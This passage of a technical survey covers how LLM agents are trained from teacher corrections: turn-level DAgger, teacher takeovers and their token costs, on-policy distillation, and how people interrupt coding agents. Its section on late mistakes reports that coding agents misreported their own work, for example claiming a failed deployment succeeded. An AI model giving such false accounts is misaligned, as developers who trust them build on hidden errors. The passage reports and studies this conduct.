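If the teacher takes over at turn 10 and finishes at turn 40, most of its labels come from states that the teacher created. Li, Qiang and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting DAgger in the Era of LLM-Agents*, instead apply DAgger with each turn as one decision. β is the chance that the teacher's command is executed at a given turn, and the teacher labels every turn either way. After each batch of sessions, the researchers fine-tune the student on these labels, lower β and collect a new batch. They lower β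 gradually instead of dropping it to 0 after the first round, because a weak student acting alone soon gets stuck, and the teacher would then be labelling sessions that were making no progress.

The student models had 4 and 8 billion parameters, and the teacher, Qwen3-Coder, had 30 billion. Every method trained on 2,338 bug-fixing tasks except reinforcement learning, which used a subset of 293 chosen for moderate difficulty. The scores are for the 466 SWE-bench Verified tasks that the researchers could build.

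| Training | 4B student | 8B student |
|---|---|---|
| None | 11.2% | 7.7% |
| Reinforcement learning from test results | 11.6% | 8.2% |
| Cloning | 22.9% | 23.4% |
| On-policy distillation | 23.4% | 26.2% |
| Student starts, teacher finishes | 24.5% | 27.3% |
| Turn-level DAgger | 27.3% | 29.8% |

For the 4B student, turn-level DAgger solved about 20 more tasks than cloning and 18 more than distillation. The three methods ranked in the same order for both students, which makes chance a less likely explanation. In the version in the fifth row, the teacher also labels the turns that the student takes, and the student's share of each session grows during training, so the result is not a test of the recipe from Lauffer and colleagues.

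Li and colleagues also checked whether the student behaved like the teacher when working alone, by comparing the two models' token probabilities on 100 sessions the student ran. Their measure is 0 when the probabilities are identical. As the number of training examples grew, the difference with cloning fell from about 0.27 to 0.10, then rose to 0.126. With turn-level DAgger, it stayed near 0.10. On a fixed set of 100 test tasks, cloning peaked at 20% and ended at 19%, so adding more of the teacher's own runs had stopped helping, as extra laps had in the kart game. Turn-level DAgger reached 26%.

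In most of its failures, the 4B student submitted a patch that did not fix the bug. Only 2.1% of its sessions, about ten, ended without a patch. Li and colleagues nevertheless consider the length of text the model can handle the main remaining obstacle, because over half of the sessions that ended without a patch had run out of room.

### Adding only a few teacher turns

A teacher can show the student something useful without finishing the task. *Learning from Teacher Continuations at Student States* (2026) reproduces a session in a simulated science laboratory where a 1.7B student had to find some animals outdoors. For ten turns the student tried to go to "outside", open "outside" and look around, but it never tried the door. The teacher opened the door on its first turn and finished the task four turns later.

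Ye, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *A Few Teacher Steps Go a Long Way*, study how long such a continuation should be. Their basic recipe is:

1. Clone a first student from a set of full teacher demonstrations.
2. Let this student attempt each training task from start to finish, and pick one turn of the session at random.
3. Restore the session to that turn and let the teacher act for a fixed number of turns, such as three.
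4. Keep the teacher's turns whether or not they would have led to success.
5. Retrain from the original base model on demonstrations and continuations together, with the loss on the teacher's turns only.

They tested the recipe on HotpotQA (answering questions with a search engine, at most 5 turns), TB-Dev (70 command-line tasks, at most 32 turns) and ALFWorld (household tasks described in text, at most 50 turns). The students had 3, 8 and 0.5 billion parameters, respectively. The table gives the shortest continuation that clearly beat the first student and at least matched the best student trained only on demonstrations. Brackets show 95% confidence intervals, and the last column compares the total teacher cost with that of the best demonstration-only student.

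| Benchmark | Teacher turns | Gain over first student (points) | Gain over best cloned student (points) | Teacher cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 2 | 1.55 [1.19, 1.91] | 0.50 [0.14, 0.86] | 20% lower |
| TB-Dev | 3 | 7.65 [1.77, 13.65] | 5.43 [0.43, 10.41] | 83% lower |
| ALFWorld | To the end | 3.96 [1.45, 6.53] | 1.12 [−1.49, 3.82] | 5% lower |

The 83% saving partly reflects how little the extra demonstrations achieved. The cloned students for TB-Dev trained on between 1,520 and 15,209 demonstrations, while the corrected student needed 1,520 demonstrations and 760 short continuations. The interval for the corrected student's gain is also wide, because there were only 70 tasks.

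On TB-Dev, a single teacher turn left the student about where it had started. Three turns scored 7.76 points higher than one and raised the teacher cost by only 11%. They did about as well as letting the teacher finish, although the uncertainty was around six points either way. On ALFWorld, five turns used 22% fewer teacher tokens than letting the teacher finish and scored 1.77 points lower, a difference that could be chance. Three turns were clearly worse, by 3.82 points.

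Checking the outcome mattered less than the first recipe implies. On HotpotQA and ALFWorld, discarding the teacher's failed continuations made no clear difference to accuracy. Continuing only the sessions the student had failed, and keeping the successes, saved 30% of the teacher cost on HotpotQA and 42% on ALFWorld. It also reduced accuracy by 0.48 points on HotpotQA and 1.40 on ALFWorld, though only the HotpotQA loss was statistically clear. Keeping only the first three to five teacher turns of each continuation recovered most of the loss. Ye and colleagues suspect that the late turns of a long continuation are poor examples because they often show a teacher struggling.

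They also found that reinforcement learning needed four to six times as much computing as the one-turn recipe to reach the same accuracy on HotpotQA. However, their study covers only one round of corrections and offers no rule for choosing the number of teacher turns. The savings in dollars depend on estimates of how much of the teacher's input the provider could reuse.

### What a teacher turn costs

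That reuse is why three turns cost hardly more than one. Model providers charge for every token a model reads and writes, but they charge much less for input the model has just processed, because they can store the intermediate results in a *cache*. Suppose a million tokens cost $3 as new input, $0.30 as cached input and $15 as output. The student's record has 30,000 tokens, and each teacher turn has 500.

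The first teacher turn costs 30,000 × $3/1,000,000 = $0.09 to read the record and 500 × $15/1,000,000 = $0.0075 to write the command, which is about $0.098 in total. On the next turn, the record is in the cache, so reading it costs $0.009 and the turn costs $0.0165. Ignoring the growth of the record, the price per turn falls as follows:

| Consecutive teacher turns | Total | Per turn |
|---|---|---|
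| 1 | $0.098 | $0.098 |
| 3 | $0.131 | $0.044 |
| 5 | $0.164 | $0.033 |
| 20 | $0.411 | $0.021 |

If each turn also adds 2,000 new tokens of commands and results, five turns cost about $0.038 each instead of $0.033. Five one-turn takeovers in different sessions would cost $0.49 in total, three times as much, but would cover more of the student's states.

Keeping only successful sessions raises the cost per usable turn of long continuations. If the teacher takes 20 turns to finish and 62.3% of the sessions pass their tests, as in the 32B experiment, each surviving session costs $0.66, or $0.033 per turn, the same per-turn cost as an unfiltered five-turn continuation. Lauffer and colleagues also tried a harder batch of tasks, where only 12% of the corrected sessions passed, which would raise the cost to about $0.17 per usable turn. *Capable Teacher, Myopic Scorer* (2026) also reports low success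 rates on a simulated shopping site, where a 30B teacher finished only 14% of its takeovers from one student's sessions and 32% from another's.

Turn-level DAgger requests a command from the teacher at every turn, including those where the student acts. Lauffer points out that this can force the teacher to reprocess the whole record each time, unless the system preserves the cache. Without the cache, a 40-turn session would take much more computation.

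### Changing only the turn that went wrong

A randomly chosen switching turn often comes before the student has made a mistake or long after it. *PivotOPD* (He, Chang and colleagues, 2026) looked for the turn where failed ALFWorld sessions went wrong. At each turn, a planner with full knowledge of the simulated house calculated the fewest actions needed to complete the task. The paper calls an action a *pivotal mistake* if it increases that number or makes the task impossible. For example, taking a tomato when the task requires an egg is a pivotal mistake because the student then has to put the tomato down again.

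The researchers replayed 72 failed sessions of an 8B model, each of them from its first pivotal mistake.

| Change to the session | Success after replay |
|---|---|
| None | 8% |
| Planner's action at one later turn | 17% |
| Planner's action in place of the mistake | 59% |
| Mistake kept, planner's actions for the next two turns | 58% |

In these sessions, two turns of help right after the mistake worked as well as preventing it. But ALFWorld lists the available actions at each turn, and its planner is never wrong. Coding sessions have neither, so a teacher model has to read the finished session and guess where it went wrong. He et al. combine training on these guesses with reinforcement learning. Their method raised a student model's score on SWE-bench Verified by 3.2 points, compared with 0.2 for standard on-policy distillation.

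Yu, Bi and colleagues (2026), in *Co-Evolving Harnesses and Models*, corrected even less. Their student, a 30B Qwen model, worked on seven kinds of business tasks, such as auditing payrolls and restructuring code. An automated search had already adapted the *harness* (the instructions, tools and checks around the model) to this student. For each failed session, a program found the single turn where it went wrong. The expert, Gemini 3.1 Pro, wrote three replacements for that turn, and a model acting as judge picked the best. The rest of the session stayed as recorded. The training set had only about 500 examples, about 400 of them corrections.

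Success rose from 78.0% to 79.7%, which could be noise, since the standard errors are 0.7 to 1 point. Cloning the expert's complete runs lowered success to 63.1%, with losses on all seven tasks. Before the harness was adapted to the student, the same kind of cloning had raised success from 29.2% to 35.5%.

Yu and colleagues attribute the damage to planning. The cloned student used more of the expert's knowledge, but planning faults rose from 1.1% to 14.6% of its failures. The original student finished one payroll audit in 14 to 20 steps. The cloned student produced the correct answer, then kept checking it for the rest of a 78-step session and never submitted it. The corrections avoided this problem but closed little of the gap to the expert, which scored 93.6% with the same harness.

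When a turn is replaced after the session ends, the later steps still follow from the original mistake. In *Harness-Zero* (2026), a supervising model replaces the student's next response during the task, then returns control, so the remaining steps follow from the correction. The supervisor's instructions require the student to do most of the work.

In *Opera*, Mei, Hu and colleagues (2026) let the student take every action. A stronger model reviews the session at regular intervals and after events such as repeated errors. If it finds a problem, it writes a note with the evidence, the change needed and a test for whether the problem is solved. To see whether such sessions make good training data, the researchers fine-tuned two copies of a 9B student on sessions from 67 tasks. One copy trained on the student's own sessions with advice from a 27B model, and the other on sessions run entirely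 by that 27B model. Both were tested without an adviser.

| Training data | New repositories in SWE-Bench Pro | Terminal-Bench 2.1 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 28.7% | 23.6% |
| Sessions run by the 27B model | 39.5% | 7.9% |
| Student's sessions with advice | 38.9% | 25.8% |

Both students improved equally on the kind of task they had trained on, but their results differed on Terminal-Bench, which uses another task format and harness. There, the student trained by cloning lost two-thirds of its ability, while training on the advised sessions did no harm. The advised student also trained successfully on its own actions, whereas doing so had harmed the 32B student of Lauffer and colleagues. The advice may have prevented the loops and dead ends that the mask and filter are meant to exclude.

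### Choosing which failures to send to the teacher

The gates in robotics estimate whether the learner is in trouble. In *When and What to Teach*, Zhang, Cao and colleagues (2026) study a web agent whose failure is already known, and ask instead whether the teacher is likely to do better. Their student, a 3B model, receives a stream of tasks such as filling in forms. When it fails, the teacher, GPT-4o, may attempt the same task from the beginning. This is a fresh demonstration rather than a takeover, but the method must still decide when to use the teacher.

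The system remembers every earlier failure on which it called the teacher and whether the teacher succeeded. For a new failure, it finds the most similar past tasks and estimates the teacher's chance of success as

p = Σ wᵢyᵢ / Σ wᵢ

where yᵢ is 1 if the teacher solved past task i and 0 if not, and the weight wᵢ is larger for more similar tasks. It calls the teacher if p is at least 0.30 or 0.35, depending on the benchmark. It also calls if it has seen too few similar tasks to judge. Suppose the three closest tasks have weights of 0.8, 0.6 and 0.4, and the teacher solved only the last. Then p = 0.4/1.8, or about 0.22, and the system saves its money.

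Without the gate, the teacher had failed on 41 of 87 calls in one experiment. With the gate and a second step that trains only on the most informative turns, teacher calls fell by an average of 22.6% and training computation by 52.1%. The student's success rose by three tasks out of 125 in one of the four comparisons and fell by two to four tasks in the others. Zhang and colleagues call this "comparable", but some of the savings may have lowered the student's success. The gate also steers teaching away from tasks that the teacher finds hard, so the student never learns them.

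### Larger models and longer tasks

The students in these studies have 0.5 to 32 billion parameters, and their sessions run to tens of turns. They are weak by current standards. In the tests by Mei and colleagues, Qwen3.8, a 27B model, solved 75% of a sample from SWE-Bench Pro without advice. The students of Lauffer and colleagues and Li and colleagues solved at most 40% of the older SWE-bench Verified. Gains measured on weak students may not carry over to stronger ones, which make fewer basic mistakes.

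He and colleagues found a pivotal mistake in 59% of failed ALFWorld sessions across three models, the largest with 235 billion parameters. The first such mistake typically came at turn 8 to 12 of 30, and the models then spent another 18 to 21 turns without recovering. The largest model still had this problem, but the researchers did not train it on corrections.

On DeepSWE, a set of original engineering tasks that take many steps, Mei and colleagues tested advice during the session without any training. Advice from GPT-5.6 Sol raised the 27B model's success rate from 32.4% to 41.3%. The 9B model solved none of the tasks with or without advice, which suggests that corrections help little when the student can't carry them out.

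For sessions of hundreds of turns, developers have so far published mainly methods other than mid-task correction. *MindForge* (2026) trains a student to imitate teacher runs that average about 180 turns and reach 477. It rewrites faulty reasoning in those runs, but the faults are the teacher's, so the student is not trained on corrections of its own mistakes. *IQuest-Q1* (2026) uses on-policy distillation from four specialised teachers, including one for long coding tasks.

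Even cloning gets harder when sessions are long. In *SWE-Master* (2026), most of the tasks the teachers solved took 20 to 60 turns, and the success rate fell as sessions got longer. A filter that keeps only successes therefore leaves few long sessions to learn from. Adding more long sessions may not help either. *Selecting Long-Horizon Trajectories for Reliable and Efficient Terminal-Agent Training* (2026) reports that students trained on very long sessions kept acting after they should have stopped. Training first on short sessions and then on a selected half of the long ones gave a more reliable agent than training on all the long ones.

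Takeovers late in such sessions would also be expensive. If the record grows by 1,500 tokens per turn, as in the 20-turn example, it reaches 270,000 tokens at turn 180. At the same illustrative prices, the teacher's first turn at that point would cost about $0.82, more than eight times as much as at turn 20.

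## Checking that the expert can recover from the learner's position

A correction is only worth collecting if the expert knows what to do in a state it would not have reached itself, and even an expert that does the task well may not. *Better than Your Teacher* (Choudhury and Sodhi, 2025) gives the example of an agent that has to heat a mug and put it in a cabinet. If the agent has put the wrong object in the microwave, the expert must first take it out, a step that no ordinary demonstration of the task shows. A teacher model may also carry on from the mistakes in the session record without correcting them.

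### Rating the student's tokens or writing new ones

In *on-policy distillation*, the student writes the whole run and the teacher only rates it. Training minimizes the following sum, averaged over the student's runs:

Σ_t KL( S(· | h_t) ‖ T(· | h_t) )

Here h_t is everything before token t, and S and T are the probabilities that the student and the teacher give to each possible next token. The KL (Kullback–Leibler) divergence is the average of log S − log T over tokens drawn from the student's probabilities, and it is zero when the two models agree. Researchers call this version *reverse KL* because the average follows the student and not the teacher. In practice, training often uses only the token y_t that the student wrote, with the score

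log T(y_t | h_t) − log S(y_t | h_t)

A positive score makes the token more probable, and a negative score makes it less probable. If the student gave a token a probability of 40% and the teacher gave it 2%, the score is −3.0. If the student gave it 30% and the teacher gave it 60%, the score is +0.69.

DAgger-style training has the teacher write its own action a in the same state, then trains the student to minimize −log S(a | h_t). This works with any teacher whose output the engineer can read. Distillation needs the teacher's token probabilities, and Li and colleagues point out that closed models such as GPT and Gemini don't provide them. Scores on sampled tokens also give the student no direct information about a good action it never tries.

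*Beyond On-Policy vs. Off-Policy* (Gao, Zou and Marttinen, 2026) compared training on teacher-written and student-written actions across three models and four agent benchmarks. The teacher was a frozen copy of the student plus written task guidance. Teacher-written actions in the student's states gave the highest success rate in 10 of the 12 model-benchmark combinations. When the student wrote the actions too, the success rate was the lowest in all 12, at 3.6 to 14.4 points below that for teacher-written actions. Part of the reason is that the teacher struggles to complete an action the student has begun badly. In states with an uncorrected error, 80.2% of the 8B teacher's own actions were appropriate, compared with 56.2% when it had to continue from the student's reasoning and half of the student's command. Mixing in a modest share of fully student-written data still helped, especially late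 in training.

### The cold start

Distillation starts slowly when a weak student acts alone, because the student fails nearly every run. Li and colleagues' untrained 4B and 8B students solved only 5% and 2% of their held-out tasks. After 3,000 training samples, the 4B student solved 13% of 100 SWE-bench Verified tasks with distillation and 20% with turn-level DAgger, in which the teacher takes some of the turns.

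The usual remedy is to train the student on the teacher's own answers early on. *Rethinking On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models* (2026) first fine-tunes a 1.7B student on a 4B teacher's answers to 200,000 mathematics prompts, excluding incomplete and repetitive answers. *SG-OPD* (2026) mixes a few verified teacher answers into early training and then phases them out.

Training on failed runs can also make the learner worse. In *Correcting or Continuing?*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a capable 1.7B student only on competition problems that it often got wrong. All eight configurations they counted, most of them forms of distillation, lost accuracy, although the student's probabilities kept moving closer to the teacher's. The same training code improved a weaker student on school mathematics from 43.6% to 48.2%. They argue that a teacher reading a wrong step gives high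 probability to text that continues from it, so a student that matches the teacher learns to continue the error. The main test had only 30 problems, and three training runs of one configuration changed accuracy by 0, −6.7 and −20 points, so the direction of the effect is better supported than its size.

### Measuring the recovery gap

Ma, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *How Should Teachers Be Prepared?*, measured how much accuracy a teacher loses when it continues a student's work. They cut a 1.7B student's answers to mathematics problems at four depths and had a 4B teacher continue from each cut, keeping everything the student had written up to that point. The *recovery gap* is the teacher's accuracy from the start of the problem minus its average accuracy over the four cuts. The table gives averages over eight benchmarks, in percent, for three versions of the teacher.

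| Teacher | From the start | 20% cut | 40% cut | 60% cut | 80% cut | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 57.80 | 56.56 | 55.63 | 52.04 | 50.39 | 4.14 |
| After ordinary reinforcement learning | 61.60 | 58.77 | 56.39 | 51.26 | 50.18 | 7.45 |
| After training on student prefixes | 60.20 | 60.15 | 57.30 | 55.59 | 53.76 | 3.50 |

The original teacher's score already dropped slightly when it continued from the first fifth of the student's answer, and it dropped by 7.4 points from the first four-fifths. The teacher had its full token allowance for the continuation, so a shortage of tokens does not explain the drop. The drop was moderate, though. On two of the eight benchmarks the teacher did slightly better when continuing, and even from the longest prefix it solved far more than the 22.5% that the student solved alone. But Ma and colleagues did not select prefixes that contained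 mistakes. A correction loop collects mostly those, so the drop there may well be larger.

Ordinary reinforcement learning made the teacher 3.8 points better at solving problems from the start but only 0.5 points better at continuing partial solutions. A higher benchmark score is therefore weak evidence that a model will be better at correcting a learner.

### Training the teacher on the student's mistakes

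The third teacher in the table comes from Prep-OPD, Ma and colleagues' proposed method. They cut each student answer at up to two random points and had the teacher write eight continuations from each point. They then used reinforcement learning to train the teacher to favour continuations that reached the right answer. The student's part stayed fixed, so the training changed only how the teacher continues.

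The prepared teacher then trains the student by distillation and sometimes takes over the writing, following a rule from *Pass the Baton* (2026). The teacher takes over when its most probable next token is a word such as "Wait" or "Actually" and no such word is among the student's five most probable tokens. It writes at most 256 tokens each time, up to twice per answer, and rates every token in the mixed text. The table shows the 1.7B student's average accuracy on the eight benchmarks.

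| Teacher | Rating only | Rating and short takeovers |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 39.96% | 45.33% |
| After ordinary reinforcement learning | 39.37% | 45.35% |
| After training on student prefixes | 41.26% | 47.65% |

Prep-OPD's reported score of 47.65% is 8.28 points above standard distillation's 39.37%. Takeovers alone account for about 6 of those points. Preparing the teacher adds about 1.9 points without takeovers and 2.3 with them. Ordinary reinforcement learning made the teacher stronger but did not improve the student. *Demystifying On-Policy Distillation* (2026) likewise reports that the strongest teacher is not necessarily the best one, and that results depend on whether the teacher's token scores separate the student's correct answers from its wrong ones.

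The prepared teacher also helped a 0.6B student whose mistakes it had never seen. These results all come from math problems solved in a single answer, where a bad step changes only the text, while a bad step in an agent task may also change files.

### How much of the run the teacher should write

Takeovers brought most of the gain, but in *From Dissonance to Orchestration*, Wang, Ren and colleagues (2026) found diminishing returns from making them longer. In their tests on mathematics problems, the accuracy of the mixed answers grew with the logarithm of the takeover's length, so each doubling added about the same number of points. The departure from the student's own behaviour also grew logarithmically. They measured this departure by how much less probable the teacher's tokens were under the student than under the teacher.

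They then trained a 0.6B student with answers capped at 515 tokens. Without takeovers, its accuracy peaked at 67.0%. Intervention at 15.6% raised the peak to 68.5%, and intervention at 31.5% lowered it to 64.5%. All these students got worse after their peak, but the one with the most intervention kept about 2.25 times as large a share of its peak accuracy as the one with none. The 1.5-point gain came from one deliberately restricted set-up, so it doesn't establish the best amount of intervention. Harder problems also needed longer takeovers.

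Wang and colleagues therefore vary how much the teacher writes. In their method, MAESTRO, the teacher takes over when the two models' probabilities differ strongly over a paragraph, and writes more when they differ more. The teacher's share fell from about 16% to about 5% as the student improved, much like a decaying β in DAgger. The 1.7B student reached 47.12% with MAESTRO, compared with 45.18% with the rule from *Pass the Baton*.

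### A teacher that can finish may still rate badly

The difference between acting and rating is clearer in agent tasks. In *Capable Teacher, Myopic Scorer*, a 9B teacher took over eight times from each of the states where an untrained 4B student differed most from it. The teacher finished 44.2% of these household tasks in ALFWorld, compared with 39.9% for the student from the same states. On a shopping site the teacher finished 10.2% and the student 6.1%, and in a simulated science laboratory the teacher finished 27.5% and the student 18.6%. The paper concludes that the teacher can still handle the student's states, which is generous for the shopping site, where about nine in ten takeovers failed.

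The student learned poorly from the teacher's ratings even where the teacher's takeovers succeeded. After distillation, it ran out of turns in a third of its household and laboratory tasks and in over half of its shopping tasks. Looking in one more place is rarely wrong by itself, so a teacher that rates one token at a time does little to discourage it. When the researchers added one of the teacher's successful takeovers to its input, the teacher gave the student's hesitant words lower probabilities. They fine-tuned a copy of the teacher to give those lower probabilities without seeing the takeover, then distilled from the copy. The 4B student succeeded in 81.9% of ALFWorld tasks, compared with 65.8% after ordinary distillation.

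### Waiting for the outcome before correcting

Lyu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Student-Centered Distillation Narrows the Agentic Gap Between Small and Large LLMs*, raise a different objection to classical DAgger, which has the expert label every step with the right action and assumes the labels are correct. An expert can usually judge a robot arm's movement from the current state, but a search query or a file edit may look sensible until a later result shows it was a mistake. A teacher model also makes mistakes of its own.

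Their method, SCoRe, delays the judgement:

1. The student clones a small set of teacher demonstrations, then attempts new tasks from start to finish.
2. If the final answer is wrong, the teacher reads the whole session, finds the earliest mistake and rewrites only that step.
3. The student continues from the corrected step. If it fails again, the teacher corrects the next mistake, up to five times.
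4. Only sessions that end in success become training data.
5. Reinforcement learning then starts the student just before its original mistake. It earns a large reward for solving the task, and otherwise a smaller one for reproducing the teacher's correction.

A 7B student with a 72B teacher averaged 43.0 on eight mathematics and question-answering benchmarks with cloning, 46.1 after training on corrections and 52.3 after reinforcement learning. The teacher scored 51.1. Two-thirds of the student's gain over cloning came from reinforcement learning, the last stage.

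The filter can keep corrections that didn't help, because a student may succeed on a second attempt by luck, as happened in a few of the uncorrected *PivotOPD* replays. Letting the student continue from the same point without the teacher's fix would show how often this happens. The filter also discards good corrections that the student couldn't follow up on. *MiRL* (2026) instead checks each correction before executing it, and drops the session if the teacher fails the check three times.

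Lyu and colleagues also prove that SCoRe's errors grow only in proportion to the horizon. However, the proof assumes that a student who agrees with the teacher does as well in its own states as the teacher does in the teacher's states. It therefore assumes that the teacher can recover from the student's states, and Lyu and colleagues describe the result as conditional.

Li and colleagues' results are the best evidence against the claim that DAgger doesn't suit language-model agents. Turn-level DAgger accepts the teacher's label at every turn and still beat cloning and distillation on bug fixing, perhaps because a wrong label does little harm if the agent doesn't execute it, as in the theory of noisy experts. Neither team tested the other's method, so filtering might improve turn-level DAgger further.

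### Experts who know too much

An expert may recover badly only because it lacks information. Choudhury and Sodhi address this with LEAP, a DAgger loop in which the teacher sees a *privileged state*, facts that are available in training but hidden from the student. In ALFWorld, these include where each object is. The teacher, GPT-4o, rewrites the reasoning and actions in the student's failed sessions. One round raised an 8B student's success rate on new tasks from 65.7% to 91.0%, while GPT-4o without the privileged state reached 65.7%. The 8B model also reached 91.8% in two rounds when its teacher was a copy of itself with the privileged state, so the information mattered more there than the teacher's size.

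But a privileged expert can give corrections that the student has no way to work out. Choudhury and Sodhi's guarantee for the best learned policy is

J(π)/T ≥ J(π_E)/T − H(ε + γ)

J is the expected total reward, π_E is the expert, γ is the average regret, and H is a recoverability coefficient like u. The *realizability gap* ε is the average difference between the expert's action probabilities and those of the best policy that sees only the history. Giving the expert more information can both raise its reward and widen this gap.

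One experiment compared five prompts that told the teacher to use more or less of the privileged state, which the student can't see. After one round, students succeeded in 73.1% of tasks with the least informed teacher, 91% with the middle one and 5.2% with the most informed. When the task was to find a kettle, the most informed teacher sent the student straight to stoveburner 4 because the kettle was there. The middle teacher chose the same burner but explained that kettles are more often on stoves than in drawers. A student can apply that reason in a new house, whereas the most informed teacher's correction teaches it to state locations it can't know.

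### A test before collecting data

The takeover check for estimating u is more informative when the engineer runs it at several depths. It requires sessions that the engineer can restore partway through.

1. Sample tasks the learner has failed. Run the expert on them from the start, several times each, because failed tasks are harder than average.
2. Restore each failed session at 20%, 40%, 60% and 80% of its length. Let the expert finish with the turns that remain, and record how often it succeeds.
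3. Let the learner continue from the same points without help. This shows how many successes are luck.

Suppose the results look like this.

| Starting point | Expert succeeds | Learner succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| Start of task | 70% | 10% |
| 20% | 66% | 10% |
| 40% | 60% | 8% |
| 60% | 36% | 6% |
| 80% | 12% | 4% |

Takeovers are worth collecting up to about 40% of the way through the session. For later takeovers, the engineer should first find out why the expert fails. If the expert has too few turns left, an earlier takeover or a larger turn budget may be enough. If it accepts the learner's wrong theory, training it on the learner's prefixes may help. If it lacks facts, privileged information may help, provided that each correction could be inferred from what the learner has seen.

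With 50 tasks, a success rate near 50% is uncertain by about 14 points either way, so 50 tasks are enough to reveal a collapse like the one in the table but not a gap of 4 points. With 400 tasks, the uncertainty is about 5 points. Repeated runs on the same task reduce the noise from the expert's random choices but don't make up for having few tasks.

The test should also match the planned training. If the expert will replace single turns in training, it should replace one turn in the test and then hand control back to the learner. If the plan is on-policy distillation, the engineer should also check that the teacher's token scores are higher on the learner's successful runs than on its failed ones.

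## Using people's interruptions to correct software agents on long tasks

A teacher model can read a long session record in seconds, so engineers can use it to correct thousands of sessions. People read far more slowly, but they already correct coding agents every day while doing their own work. Whether those corrections can train the agents depends on how often people make them, what they contain and how long it takes to make one after the agent has worked for hours.

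### How people supervise coding agents now

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) has the largest set of measurements. Anthropic makes Claude Code, an agent that edits files and runs commands at a developer's request. The unit in studies of its use is the *user turn*, which is everything the agent does between two messages from the person. One user turn can therefore contain many of the single-command turns described in earlier sections.

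At the time of Anthropic's study, Claude Code asked for permission before each action unless the user switched this off. People with fewer than 50 sessions let it run without any approval in about 20% of their sessions, and people with around 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. But experienced users also interrupted more often, in about 9% of user turns compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving every step to watching and stepping in. Experienced users may also bring harder tasks, which need more human input.

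The agent can also stop by itself to ask a question. Anthropic found that Claude Code did this more often than people interrupted it, and more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) studied almost 18,000 sessions that open-source developers chose to publish, and found that people interrupted in 4.5% of user turns while Claude Code asked for clarification in about 3%. The two studies covered different groups of users, which may explain some of the difference in their results.

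Among Anthropic's staff, the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December 2025, while the success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. Claude itself judged which tasks were hard and which succeeded.

Step-by-step approval has become rarer since then. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), new sessions on its individual and team plans began using an automated checker in August 2026 that allows safe actions and blocks risky ones. Cursor, which makes a code editor with a built-in agent, reports that only about 7% of chats in its similar mode interrupt the user for approval.

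| What the person does | How often | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Interrupts the agent while it works | 5% of user turns (new users) to 9% (experienced) | Anthropic, February 2026 |
| Objects after the agent has finished a turn | About 46% of prompts | Baumann and colleagues |
| Rejects a request to run a single action | 3% of requests | Anthropic, August 2026 |
| Rejects a plan the agent proposes | 39% of plans | Anthropic, August 2026 |

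### What a correction contains

A robot operator who takes over supplies the right action at every step, while a developer usually corrects a coding agent with a sentence. Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, studied 20,574 published sessions and used a language model to extract 16,118 episodes in which a developer visibly objected to the agent's work. 9% of these episodes reached a visible resolution. In 91.5% of the resolved episodes, the agent fixed the problem after the developer complained, and in 5.5% the developer said they had taken over the work.

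The true share of takeovers is probably higher, because a developer who edits a file directly leaves no trace in the conversation. But people also seem to rewrite little of the agents' code. Baumann and colleagues compared the code agents wrote with the code developers committed (saved to the project's permanent history). About 59% of the agents' code survived. People dropped most of the rest, and the published breakdown implies that they overwrote only about 3% with their own code. Dropped code shows that something was unwanted, but not what should replace it.

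Many interruptions aren't corrections. In Anthropic's sample of 500,000, 32% supplied missing technical context or a correction, and 17% came because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. In another 14%, the person had enough help to continue alone or wanted to take the next step themselves, and in 5% the requirements had changed. A method that treats the steps before every interruption as mistakes would mislabel good work in many of these cases, just as it would when a driver takes over to stop at a shop.

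Corrections are also infrequent. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), which covers about 400,000 sessions, reports about ten actions per user turn. If people interrupt 5% to 9% of turns, they interrupt once every 110 to 200 actions, and an interruption adds context or a correction roughly once every 350 to 600 actions. People object much more often after the agent has finished, but the number of objections per hour falls as the agent works longer between messages. If an agent reported back every three hours and people objected to 46% of its reports, they would correct it about once every six and a half hours of work.

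### Mistakes that surface late

Tang and colleagues found that the agent had misreported its own work in 22.6% of the episodes, for example by claiming that a deployment had succeeded when the next message showed it had not. That share rose between February 2025 and April 2026, although the overall rate of objections fell. A developer who believes a false report builds on the mistake and may discover it days later, when it is no longer clear from the session record where the mistake began. Even for mistakes that developers did notice, the study's classifier could not determine the cause from the log in 27% of episodes overall and in about half of the episodes involving faulty code.

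Developers don't catch all of an agent's mistakes. Baumann and colleagues ran a security scanner on each project before and after every commit. Commits in which the agent wrote at least 99% of the code introduced 0.47 vulnerabilities per thousand lines, compared with 0.12 when people wrote all of it. The agent may not account for the whole gap, since the two kinds of commit may involve different work. Still, developers accepted the code that contained these vulnerabilities. A method that treats the absence of an objection as mild approval, as Expert Intervention Learning does for robots, would teach the agent that this code was acceptable.

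### Supervisors out of their depth

Coding agents let people attempt work they couldn't do alone. Anthropic (2025) surveyed 132 of its engineers and researchers and found that they were increasingly succeeding at tasks outside their normal expertise. But people are weaker sources of corrections on tasks outside their expertise.

The study of 400,000 sessions gives some idea of how much weaker. It rated each user's knowledge of the task at hand, not their job title. Among sessions that ran into trouble, 4% of those led by novices ended in success that could be verified from the log, such as passing tests, compared with 15% of those led by experts. Novices also gave up on 19% of their troubled sessions without any code written, compared with 5% to 7% for everyone else. The comparison controls for the type and estimated value of the work. But the classifier rated people as more expert when they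 corrected the agent more than the agent corrected them, so users whose sessions happened to go well may have looked more expert than they were.

Moderate knowledge of the task brought most of the benefit. Intermediate users rescued about as many troubled sessions as experts did, at least when partial successes were counted. A correction loop may not need specialists, but it does need a way to detect when a supervisor is a beginner at the task.

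### Returning to the first wrong step

An engineer can restore a coding session to an earlier state, so a person can correct the first wrong step long after the agent made it. A correction by snapshot and replay works like this:

1. After each action, the system saves a copy of the agent's working environment, together with the session record up to that point.
2. When the task fails, the corrector restores the copy from the middle of the session and checks whether the fault is already there. If it is, the fault came earlier, and otherwise it came later. Each check halves the range, so ten checks are enough for a session of 1,000 actions.
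3. At the first wrong step, the corrector writes the right action or instruction. The system stores it as a label for that state.
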